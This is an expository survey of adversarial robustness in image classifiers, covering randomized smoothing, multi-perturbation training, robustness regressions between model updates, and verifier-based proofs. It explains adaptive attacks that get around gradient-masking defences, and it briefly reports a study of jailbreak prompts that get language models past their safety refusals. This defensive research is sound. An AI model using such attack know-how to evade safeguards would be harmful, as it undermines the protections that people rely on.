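Suppose one class occupies a ball of radius 1 in a space of 50 dimensions, and a second class occupies everything else. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a point by about 0.1 × √50 = 0.71. Copies of the ball's centre therefore mostly stay inside. A point 0.8 from the centre does worse. The noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre, so a typical copy ends up √(0.8² + 0.71²) = 1.07 from the centre, outside the ball. Smoothing shrinks the region to a radius of about 0.71:

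| Input's distance from the centre | Class | L2 distance to an error, unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inside | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | inside | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.2 | outside | 0.2 | 0.49 |

Every input in the inner class ends up closer to the decision boundary, while those in the outer class end up farther from it. At σ = 0.15, most noisy copies of even the centre land outside the ball, and the class disappears. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that a ball of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in fifty. They also prove that any class region of finite size shrinks once σ is large enough, as do narrow cone-shaped regions that extend indefinitely in one direction.

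Smoothing has a drastic effect if the network has never seen noise in training. Mohapatra and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got at least 78% of the images right in every class. With smoothing at σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 0% in at least eight of the ten classes. At least 62% of the test images therefore went from correctly classified to misclassified, which reduced their distance to the nearest error to zero.

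In practice, people train the network on noisy images first, which widens the compact regions and offsets part of the loss. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with the same σ in training and in use:

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean certified radius, all images | Mean certified radius, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
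| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The last column keeps rising because it leaves out misclassified images, as the robustness distributions in the previous section do. The mean over all images peaks around σ = 0.5 and then falls.

Cats fare worst, with accuracy dropping from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.00. At least 45% of cat images are therefore classified correctly at the lower σ but not at the higher one. According to *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which summarises this work, more of the cats lie in bounded, convex regions, which shrink, while ships mostly lie in regions that expand. That explanation fits the class accuracies, but nobody can map the regions of a real network in 3,072 dimensions to check it.

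### Does a defence have to cover other attacks?

Defenders can reply that they never claimed an L∞ defence would resist L0 or L1 perturbations. Some researchers described the MNIST network's weakness under other measures as overfitting. Tramèr and Boneh call that somewhat unfair, since the network does "exactly what it was trained to do", and their theorem suggests that the trade-off between robustness to different perturbation types may be unavoidable.

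In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) argue that the L∞ limit in the public challenge for the Madry network is unrealistic, because an image can exceed it and still look almost unaltered. They built adversarial examples on three undefended networks, using an attack that penalises both L1 and L2 size, and tested them on the hardened Madry network. At one setting, 94.5% of the examples succeeded. Their perturbations had an average L1 size of 34, but the average L∞ size was 0.97, more than three times the limit used in training.

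The reply is a sound defence of the published claim, which covers changes of up to 0.3 and isn't refuted by Sharma and Chen's examples. Those examples don't show a regression either, because they aren't compared with the distances on an undefended network. But the L0 median fell from 9 pixels to 4, so someone who replaces the undefended network with the hardened one may lose protection they already had, and they wouldn't learn this from a threat model that leaves out L0. Whether this matters depends on what an attacker can do. Drawing a few dots on a form, for example, is closer to an L0 attack than to an L∞ one.

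### Training against several kinds of change

The direct remedy is to include the other kinds of change in training. Tramèr and Boneh ran one attack of each kind on every training image and trained on whichever produced the highest loss. For CIFAR-10, they report the following percentages of 1,000 test images classified correctly, where "either" means that the attacker picks the more effective kind for each image:

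| Trained against | Unaltered | L∞, 4/255 | L1, 2000/255 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Combined training gives by far the best protection against an attacker who can choose the kind of perturbation, though it loses four to five points against each kind separately. On MNIST, training against L∞, L1 and L2 together worked less well. Robust accuracy was only 52.4% against all three and 71.7% against L∞, compared with 91.1% against L∞ for the network trained on L∞ alone. The combined network had again learned the threshold trick, which hides the gradients that L1 and L2 attacks need during training.

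A network trained on each kind of perturbation separately may still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with a partial L∞ change on MNIST, the accuracy of a network trained on both fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

A different design avoided the L0 loss on MNIST. Schott and colleagues trained a separate model of what each digit looks like and chose the digit whose model best fit the image. Compared with the undefended network, the median adversarial perturbation was larger in all three measures, at 0.23 in L∞, 2.3 in L2 and 22 pixels in L0, and accuracy on unaltered images was 99.0%. If the attacks were strong enough, these medians suggest that the trade-off is avoidable on MNIST. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, however, the same design classified only 54% of unaltered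 images correctly.

Combined training can also reduce robustness compared with training against a single kind of change. On CIFAR-10, L∞ robust accuracy was 71.0% for the network trained on L∞ changes alone and 65.7% for the one trained on both kinds. If the attacks found every weakness, at least 5.3% of the images withstood L∞ changes of 4/255 on the first network but not on the second. Those images may still be harder to attack than they were on the undefended network, but they are easier to attack than on the L∞-trained network that the second would replace.

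## Losses when one robust model replaces another

Some images resist attack on one hardened model but not on the model that replaces it, even if the new model is more robust on average. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) call these cases robustness negative flips and count them for seven published models.

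### Counting losses and gains

At a perturbation budget ε, a robustness negative flip is an input that resists every allowed change on the old model but not on the new one. For n test inputs,

RNF at ε is the fraction of the n inputs that have d(x) > ε on the old model and d(x) ≤ ε on the new one.

At ε = 0, this rate is the share of inputs that the old model classifies correctly and the new one misclassifies without any attack. At larger budgets, researchers estimate it by attacking each model separately. If the attack on the old model misses an adversarial example, they can count a flip on an input where that model was already vulnerable.

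A positive flip is the opposite case, an input that resists attack only on the new model. Let N be the share of negative flips and P the share of positive flips. Robust error, written E for the old model and E′ for the new one, is the share of inputs on which a model fails within the budget. Inputs on which both models fail cancel out, which leaves

E′ − E = N − P.

The same identity linked the images lost and gained in ordinary accuracy. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues derive it for updated malware detectors in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025). They illustrate it with two updates that change accuracy by the same amount, although one loses 1 of 10 samples and the other loses 3.

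If robust error rises when one model replaces another, the share of inputs lost is at least as large as the rise. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports a large rise. A CIFAR-10 network had 54.5% robust accuracy under an attack that distorts the image spatially, but only 11.17% after fine-tuning against L∞ changes alone, so at least 43% of the images were negative flips under the spatial attack. With an added regularisation term, robust accuracy fell from 61.5% to 47.33%, so at least 14% were.

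If robust error falls, the minimum is zero, and only a paired comparison can show how many inputs the update lost.

### Seven published CIFAR-10 models

Angioni and colleagues took seven hardened models from RobustBench and ranked them from M1, the least robust, to M7. They attacked 2,000 test images on each model with 50 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. They then compared every pair of models as if one were replacing the other.

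The new model is more robust on average in 21 of the 42 possible replacements, and all 21 caused negative flips. Their negative flip rates range from 2.50% to 6.30% and average 4.4% in the journal version by Angioni and colleagues (2025). When a less robust model replaced a more robust one, the rate reached 10.90%. The table shows four of the 21 replacements, with the gains calculated from the identity.

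| Replacement | Robust error, old | Robust error, new | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 → M2 | 44.15% | 44.05% | 6.20% | 6.30% |
| M3 → M5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 6.30% | 7.20% |
| M2 → M7 | 44.05% | 36.70% | 2.50% | 9.85% |
| M1 → M7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 3.25% | 10.70% |

Replacing M3 with M5 lowers robust error by 0.90 points. In numbers of images, the 2,000 divide as follows:

| | M5 resists | M5 fails | Total |
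|---|---|---|---|
| M3 resists | 1,043 | 126 | 1,169 |
| M3 fails | 144 | 687 | 831 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

The net improvement of 18 images comes from 144 gains and 126 losses. The losses are 10.8% of the images on which M3 had resisted the attack.

The identity is also a check on the published rates. An image gained when M5 replaces M3 is lost when M3 replaces M5, so the reverse replacement should lose 7.20%. The published rate is 7.25%, a difference of one image. Across all 21 pairs, the largest discrepancy is 0.35 points, or seven images. Perhaps the attack ran more than once and its random choices changed a few results. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on a loss of 6.30%, but they matter when comparing training methods that differ by a few tenths of a point.

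"Old" and "new" refer to robustness here, not age. M7 dates from 2019 and M6 from 2022, so replacing M6 with M7 would mean returning to an earlier model. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the flips.

### How much comes from retraining alone?

Some of these flips would probably occur even if nobody changed the training method. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of ImageNet images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of these differences were losses, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the images without changing accuracy.

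Those errors occur without an attacker. Angioni and colleagues didn't attack two separately trained copies of the same hardened model, so their results don't show how much of the 2.50% to 6.30% is due to retraining.

Language models provide some evidence that retraining also changes which attacks succeed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) measured how often models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around their safety training. These rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but only 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds.

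### Losses in language models and search systems

Even without an attacker, an updated language model can miss many questions that the old version answered correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open-weight models on the same questions. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Qwen3 was 2.1 percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but it missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. To be more accurate overall by that margin, Qwen3 must have correctly answered about 428 questions that Qwen2.5 had missed.

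Sheng and Lu report the loss as 29.3% of the previously correct answers. This is 12.2% of all questions, which is comparable with the rates above. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the flips were concentrated among the old model's low-confidence answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers.

The effect of a flip depends on what the rest of the system does with the result. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaces BM25, a keyword search that finds passages for a question-answering model, with a neural search system called BGE. On the HotpotQA benchmark, BM25 had a relevant passage among its first ten results for 6,484 questions. BGE's first ten results had none for 143 of these. The question-answering model had already answered 119 of the 143 wrong using BM25's passages. On the other 24, its answer went from right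 to wrong.

### Positive-congruent training

Yan and colleagues designed positive-congruent training (PCT) to reduce ordinary negative flips. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the new network's scores differ from the old network's. Write s(x) for the list of scores that the new network gives the labels, and s_old(x) for the old network's scores. The loss for one image is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · [α + β · c(x)] · ½‖s(x) − s_old(x)‖²,

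where c(x) is 1 if the old network classifies x correctly and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Every image has weight α, and those that the old network gets right have an additional weight β. With α = 1 and β = 5, a difference in scores costs six times as much on an image that the old network classified correctly.

The penalty measures how much the scores change, so it can be larger for a network that stays correct than for one that flips to a wrong label. Suppose the old network gives three labels the scores (3, 1, 0), and the first label is correct. A new network with scores (2, 2.1, 0) gets the image wrong and has a squared-distance term of 1.1. Another with scores (5, 1, 0) gets it right by a wider margin than the old one, but its term is 2. The penalty therefore favours the first new network, and only the ordinary loss favours the second.

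PCT still worked well in the simplest test, which was to train the same architecture twice on ImageNet. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the new network's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. When the old and new models were each a group of networks with averaged scores, negative flips fell to 1.70%, but the new model had 187 million parameters instead of 12 million. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a later method for updates that add new classes, which aims to preserve the decision margins of the old ones.

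An update with fewer losses isn't necessarily better. Ghiani and colleagues updated Android malware detectors after every three months of data and counted the malware that each updated detector no longer caught. They tested PCT combined with Synaptic Intelligence, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

| Dataset | Training | Malware lost per update | Malware detected |
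|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | Without PCT | 3.40% | 83.87% |
| ELSA | With PCT | 1.19% | 83.09% |
| TESSERACT | Without PCT | 2.92% | 85.01% |
| TESSERACT | With PCT | 1.75% | 81.18% |

On TESSERACT, the detector trained with PCT lost less of the previously detected malware but missed more malware overall. A penalty for departing from the old model can prevent gains as well as losses. Like the language-model comparison, this one involved no adversarial attacks.

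### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

PCT uses unaltered images, so it does nothing to preserve robustness. Angioni and colleagues first combined it with adversarial training by computing the whole loss on altered images, a method they call PCAT. They then proposed robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), which involves three models. The old model is the one in service, the source model is its more robust replacement, and the network in training starts as a copy of the source. For an altered image x′ = x + δ, the loss is

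γ · L(θ, x′, y) + α · ½‖s(x′) − s_src(x′)‖² + β · c(x′) · ½‖s(x′) − s_old(x′)‖²,

with γ = 1 − α − β. The γ term is ordinary adversarial training. The α term keeps the network close to the source model on every altered image, to preserve the improvement that motivated the update. The β term pulls it towards the old model, but only if the old model classifies x′ correctly. Angioni and colleagues tried four combinations of weights, all with γ at 0.1 or below, so at least 90% of the weight was on imitating the two earlier models.

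At a negative flip, imitating one of these two models conflicts with imitating the other. Suppose that on an altered image, the correct label's score leads by 3 in the old model and trails by 1 in the source. If we consider only the two imitation terms, the best compromise is the average of the two models' scores, weighted by α for the source and β for the old model. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.2, the correct label's lead is (0.7 × −1 + 0.2 × 3)/0.9 = −0.11, so the flip remains. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the lead is 1.67 and the flip disappears, but the network also moves further from the source on other inputs.

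Another weakness of the test c(x′) is that it checks the old model only on x′, which training finds using the new network's loss. The old model may classify x′ correctly and still fail on another change within the budget, so the β term also applies to some images on which the old model wasn't robust.

For the experiments, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned for 12 epochs on 40,000 images, using one-step attacks from random starting points. They chose the weights that gave the lowest sum of ordinary and robustness negative flips on 10,000 other images. They tested ten replacements in which the new model was better in both ordinary and robust accuracy and simple replacement caused at least 3% robustness negative flips. The table gives the average change compared with simply installing the new model, in percentage points:

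| Method | Ordinary error | Ordinary negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| PCAT | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

A method for preventing ordinary negative flips can badly damage robustness, as the PCT row shows. When M5 replaced M2, PCT cut ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12% but raised robustness negative flips from 5.25% to 40.35%.

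RCAT avoided that damage, but it had little effect on robustness negative flips. The average rate fell from 4.93% to 4.75%, a difference of fewer than four images in 2,000. The largest drop, from 5.40% to 4.55%, came when M5 replaced M1. The rate rose in three of the ten replacements, with the largest rise, from 4.00% to 5.00%, when M7 replaced M6. The average improvement of 0.18 points is smaller than some of the discrepancies in the published flip rates, and the results include no measure of variation across repeated training runs. They support RCAT as a way to reduce ordinary flips with little loss of robustness, but are only weak evidence that it prevents robustness regressions.

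### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Angioni and colleagues also prove that a limit on regressions needn't prevent a model from learning. Suppose training selects the network with the lowest average loss, subject to a limit on the average loss over examples that the old model got right. As the training set grows, the selected network's loss on new data approaches that of the best network that satisfies the limit, and its loss on new inputs that the old model got right approaches the permitted level. Both gaps shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of relevant examples, so halving them takes four times as many examples. The result covers robustness if "right" means right under every change within the budget.

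The theorem doesn't guarantee that regressions disappear. If the limit allows errors on 5% of the inputs that the old model handled correctly, a network that fails on 5% of them satisfies it. A limit of zero helps only if the chosen architecture can meet it. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average and with unlimited data, so after training on 40,000 images, the new model can still fail on any particular input that the old one handled correctly.

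The theorem concerns unlimited data, and it assumes that training finds the best network and that the attack finds the worst change, neither of which holds in practice. Its proof also requires the training data to be independent of the old model, but the old models here had already been trained on CIFAR-10. Angioni and colleagues note that other techniques could remove this requirement. Given these limits, the theorem is compatible with RCAT's small and uneven effect.

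### The blind spot at a fixed budget

All seven models were already hardened, and even M1 resisted the attack on 55.85% of the images. If the old model is undefended, the robustness negative flip rate can leave out every regression. An input has to be robust before it can flip, so the rate can't exceed the old model's robust accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues tested had zero robust accuracy at 8/255, so replacing it with any network would give a rate of zero at that budget.

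Four invented images show what this conceals. The distances are in grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Image | d(x), undefended | d(x), hardened | Budgets at which it counts as a negative flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | none |
| B | 3 | 2 | from 2 to just under 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 | from 1 to just under 5 |
| D | 2 | 10 | none |

At a budget of 8, robust accuracy rises from 0% to 50% with no negative flips, although B and C both became easier to attack. At 2.5, the negative flip rate is 50%. A regression counts as a negative flip only if the budget is at least the new distance and below the old one. The typical fall that Carlini and colleagues measured on MNIST in 2017, from 0.039 to 0.034, would therefore not count at the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for that dataset.

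The rates for the seven hardened models also leave out some regressions. At a budget of 8 grey levels, an image whose distance fell from 30 to 9, or from 7 to 1, doesn't count. An image whose distance fell from 8.1 to 7.9 counts as much as one whose distance fell from 30 to zero. If the attacks were accurate, the published rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of images that became easier to attack, and they don't measure how much easier those images became.

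Measuring the rate at every budget would remove the blind spot. An image whose distance falls from 5 to 1 is a negative flip over a range of budgets 4 levels wide, which equals the distance it lost. The area under a plot of the rate against the budget is therefore the average distance lost per image, counting images that lost none as zero. In the table, B lost 1 level and C lost 4, so the area for the four images is 5/4 = 1.25 levels.

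## How to establish a regression on a given input

The published flip rates come from attacks, so they don't prove that any particular input has regressed. Proving a regression requires comparing bounds on the input's minimal adversarial distance for the network before and after hardening.

### Comparing two intervals

On each network, a verifier gives a lower bound l on the distance and a successful attack gives an upper bound u. Write l₀ and u₀ for the bounds on the undefended network's distance d₀, and l₁ and u₁ for those on the hardened network's distance d₁. All four must use the same distance measure. Then:

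- If l₀ > u₁, the input has regressed, because d₁ ≤ u₁ < l₀ ≤ d₀.
- If l₁ ≥ u₀, it has not, because d₀ ≤ u₀ ≤ l₁ ≤ d₁.
- In every other case, the question stays open.

Three invented images show the possible outcomes.

| Image | Undefended, l₀ to u₀ | Hardened, l₁ to u₁ | Verdict | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 to 0.056 | 0.041 to 0.046 | regression | a fall of 0.004 to 0.015 |
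| B | 0.030 to 0.040 | 0.120 to 0.160 | no regression | a rise of 0.080 to 0.130 |
| C | 0.035 to 0.050 | 0.038 to 0.044 | open | anything from a fall of 0.012 to a rise of 0.009 |

One more verifier query may settle whether image C has regressed. Suppose we ask whether the undefended network has an adversarial example within 0.045. If the verifier proves there is none, l₀ rises to 0.045, which is above u₁, so C has regressed. If it finds one at 0.037, u₀ falls below l₁, so C has not regressed. If it finds one at 0.042 or runs out of time, C remains undecided.

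The search can stop as soon as the intervals separate, but they are certain to separate only if the regression is larger than the sum of their widths. If the two distances are nearly equal, the intervals have to be extremely narrow.

An upper bound needs only one change that produces a wrong label, while a lower bound has to rule out every wrong label. With ten classes, proving a regression therefore requires one successful attack on the hardened network and a verifier that excludes all nine wrong labels on the undefended one.

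### Why two attacks are not enough

Without a verifier, the lower bound for a correctly classified image is zero on both networks, so the two intervals always overlap. The 2017 experiment provides a check on whether attacks are still accurate enough in practice. Carlini and colleagues started each search from the result of a Carlini–Wagner attack and compared the attack's distance with the exact one. In L∞, the true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the distance the attack had found, and in many cases 30% or 40% smaller. The average regression was 12.8%, so the attack's typical error was about as large as the regression itself.

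These errors hardly affect the average. Over the 35 pairs with exact distances on both networks, the attack's mean distance rose from 0.042 to 0.180, a factor of 4.3, while the exact means give 4.2. The attack overestimated by a similar percentage on both networks, so the errors largely cancel in the ratio. For a single image, they need not cancel:

| Image | True distance, undefended | True distance, hardened | Attack, undefended | Attack, hardened |
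|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Q | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The attacks suggest a gain of 25% for image P, which has regressed, and a loss of 20% for image Q, which has improved. For each image, one attack found the true minimum and the other overestimated it by an amount that was common in 2017.

Repeating the attack from random starting points did not help much. Gradient descent found the true minimum after a small first step towards it, but taking that step requires already knowing where the minimum is. The attack's errors also tended to occur together across target labels. On the hardened network, the true distances for the digit 9 were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target label. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most targets. Attacking all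 nine labels and keeping the closest result therefore offers less protection against these errors than nine independent attempts would.

### Hidden gradients and failed searches

Poor local minima can mislead an attack on either network. Some defences also cause an error that affects only the hardened network, through gradient masking: they make its gradients useless without moving the decision boundary away. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, a layer with outputs (5.0, 4.9, 1.0) passes on (5.0, 0, 0). A tiny change to the image may turn the outputs into (4.9, 5.0, 1.0), and the layer then passes on (0, 5.0, 0). The gradient at the original image contains no information about the second unit, so an attack that follows the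 gradient can't anticipate the jump.

On such a network, the attack may find only a larger change than necessary, or none at all. Comparing this result with an accurate distance for the undefended network produces a false gain and can hide a real regression. If the attack fails in this way on the undefended network instead, the comparison produces a false regression.

False gains were common in published work. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original papers had included attacks adapted to the defence, but stronger attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, and most of the defences added no robustness.

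An adaptive attack works around whatever blocks the gradient in a particular defence. If a component has no usable gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Some attacks use only the network's outputs and need no gradient. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because each defence needs its own attack.

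A researcher who spends a week attacking the hardened network and an hour attacking the undefended one will tend to find false regressions, because a longer search can find smaller adversarial changes. Trying every adversarial example on both networks takes little compute and helps guard against this. If a change of size 0.041 fools both networks, the smallest change that fools the undefended one is at most 0.041, even if the original attack on it found only larger changes.

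Minimum-norm attacks address a different weakness, which is that PGD with a budget of 0.1 may treat images at distances of 0.03 and 0.08 alike. The Carlini–Wagner attack instead maximises

L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖,

where L is large when the altered image x′ gets a wrong label. If λ is too large, the change stays too small to fool the network. If λ is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. A binary search over λ looks for the smallest change that still works. This gives a useful upper bound for each image, but it was also the attack behind the 12% average error in 2017, on tiny networks where Carlini and colleagues found no sign that hardening had made the attack less accurate.

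### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier replaces the network with a simpler approximation that allows every output the network can produce, and usually some that it can't. If the approximation never gives a wrong label, neither does the network. If it does give one, the result is inconclusive, because the network itself may not make that error.

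Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use a construction that shows the difference. In a small version of it, the correct label leads by

0.2 + max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s),

where s is 0 for the original image and a change of size r can move it by up to r in either direction. The first unit's output is never smaller than the second's, so the lead never falls below 0.2 and no adversarial example exists at any distance.

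The simplest incomplete method computes the range of each unit separately. At r = 0.35, the first unit is at least 0.15 and the second is at most 0.35, so it can guarantee only a lead of 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.35 = 0. It can't prove a lower bound above 0.35, because it ignores that both units depend on the same s. A complete verifier can split the problem into two cases. If s is negative, the second unit is zero and the lead is at least 0.2. If s is zero or positive, both units are active and the lead is exactly 0.7. This proves that the network is right for every r, but a real network may need a huge number of splits.

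Loose approximations can leave a regression unproved but can't create a false one. Combining verifiers makes sense because the best lower bound is the largest one that any sound verifier has proved. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, tested this on MNIST with two incomplete verifiers. The more precise one alone proved 22% of the inputs robust in 156 minutes. Running the faster one first, and the other only on the remaining inputs, proved 36% robust in 72 minutes. The combination did better partly because the more precise verifier often failed to converge. At most 48% of the inputs could be robust, so the status of up to 12% remained unknown.

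### Timeouts and the gap between bounds

Complete verifiers run out of time or memory in practice. Bosman and colleagues gave each query up to an hour and tested a fixed grid of perturbation budgets, with steps of 0.002 for MNIST. For each image, they recorded the largest budget the verifier had proved safe and the smallest at which it had found an adversarial example. They call the difference the verification gap. The gap is wider than one step if queries between those two budgets fail, which they call a critical termination.

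| Network | Training | Images with critical terminations | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers | ordinary | 4.9% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, three layers | PGD | 35.1% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, four layers | ordinary | 19.4% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, four layers | PGD | 31.2% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | ordinary | 78.0% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, budget 0.3 | 100% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, seven layers | ordinary | 62.9% | 0.010 |
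| Traffic signs, seven layers | PGD | 84.6% | 0.029 |

With average gaps on both networks, a regression on the four-layer MNIST network is certain to show up only if it is larger than 0.006. The typical regression in 2017 was about 0.005. On the convolutional network, the threshold is 0.052, which is more than the average distance of 0.039 on the undefended network in 2017. Smaller regressions may still be provable on images with narrower gaps. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the verifier answered no queries for 29.8% of the images after ordinary training and 61.7% after PGD training.

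Running queries in parallel reduces the delay from slow ones. Bosman and colleagues tested two budgets at once, and if the verifier proved the larger one safe, they cancelled the query for the smaller one. On the ordinarily trained MNIST networks, this cut the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, although it used about 25% more processor time.

Bosman and colleagues have published MNIST data with upper and lower bounds for many of the same images before and after hardening. Applying the two-interval rule to those images would need no new verification.

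### Are hardened networks easier or harder to verify?

Proving a regression requires a good lower bound for the undefended network, while ruling one out usually requires a good lower bound for the hardened network.

In 2017, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 L∞ searches on the hardened network, compared with 38 on the undefended one. But Bosman and colleagues found that hardening made queries harder to finish on most of their networks. On the three-layer MNIST network, 59 times as many queries timed out after PGD training as after ordinary training, and 69 times as many after FGSM training.

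The result surprised Carlini and colleagues because the searches on the hardened network started from larger distances. They suspected that the hardened network used its nonlinear units less. To test this, they counted how many units switched between active and inactive on the way from each image to its adversarial example, but found no significant difference between the networks.

Network size may explain part of the disagreement. The 2017 networks had fewer than 100 units. Marro and Lombardi's solver also finished on more images after hardening in five of their six small architectures, and on the same number in the sixth. Bosman and colleagues' four-layer and convolutional networks have more than a million parameters. The studies also used different verifiers and different counts. The 2017 study counted completed searches for one wrong label, while the later work counted individual queries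 covering all wrong labels.

Whether hardening makes verification easier or harder also depends on the training method, even for one architecture. On a small convolutional MNIST network, DiffAI, which trains with the kind of approximation used in verification, reduced the average gap from 0.012 to 0.006, whereas PGD training of the same network increased it from 0.012 to 0.037.

On the networks that PGD training made harder to verify, regressions should be easier to prove than to rule out, because the undefended network has the tighter bounds. In the 2017 experiment, most of the missing bounds were for the undefended network, so regressions were harder to prove. Counting only the inputs where a regression was proved or ruled out could therefore overestimate or underestimate the share of regressions.

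### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved since Reluplex. Some questions in its original test set, which covered 45 collision-avoidance networks, took days, and others never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 verification competition answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

VNN-COMP has grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists eight teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track. In 2026, there were 13 tools and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

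The 94% doesn't carry over to arbitrary image classifiers. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN resolved 80% of the questions within 100 seconds each. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these questions and had removed the easiest images. But the networks were trained with a verification method, which tends to make proofs easier. Proving a regression requires a lower bound for the undefended network, which wasn't trained that way.

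Verifying MNIST networks can still be difficult on ordinary hardware. Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers without graphics processors on 90 problems involving fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of six minutes per problem. The best verifier solved 47 and the worst solved 35.

### When a verifier is wrong

If a verifier wrongly reports that the undefended network is robust within some distance, the rule can produce a false proof of regression. The same error on the hardened network can produce a false proof that nothing regressed. A false report of an adversarial example is easier to catch, because anyone can run the network on the example and measure the perturbation.

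Verification competitions don't catch every false proof, since the organisers rarely know the right answers. They count a tool's report that a network is robust as an error only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A footnote in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describes such an error in the verifier Marabou. On vision transformers, the optimisation program Marabou relied on could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected.

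In 2026, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. One tool had 955, largely because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, and the tools in second and third place had none.

The 2026 round also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the allowed change, so one tool could prove a network robust, another could "refute" the proof, and both could count as correct. Now the altered input must stay within the limit, with no tolerance. Comparing two distances requires the same strictness, because a change of 0.0401 doesn't prove that the distance is at most 0.0400.

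Troxell and colleagues calculated the exact minimal adversarial distance for some small networks, then tested verifiers at budgets just below and just above it, where the correct answers were known. At 0.999 times the exact distance, several verifiers wrongly reported an adversarial example. An error of 0.1% matters only if the two distances being compared are almost equal.

A popular verifier made a more serious error above the exact distance. It reported that networks were robust when they weren't, because of a bug in how it handled conditions joined by "or". The competition format uses such conditions to cover every wrong label in one query, so the bug affected the type of query that gives an untargeted lower bound. The developers have since fixed it.

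Someone who wants to claim a regression can reduce this risk by checking the undefended network's lower bound with a second verifier that works differently, and by attacking the network within the distance reported as safe. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Proofs about the network in use

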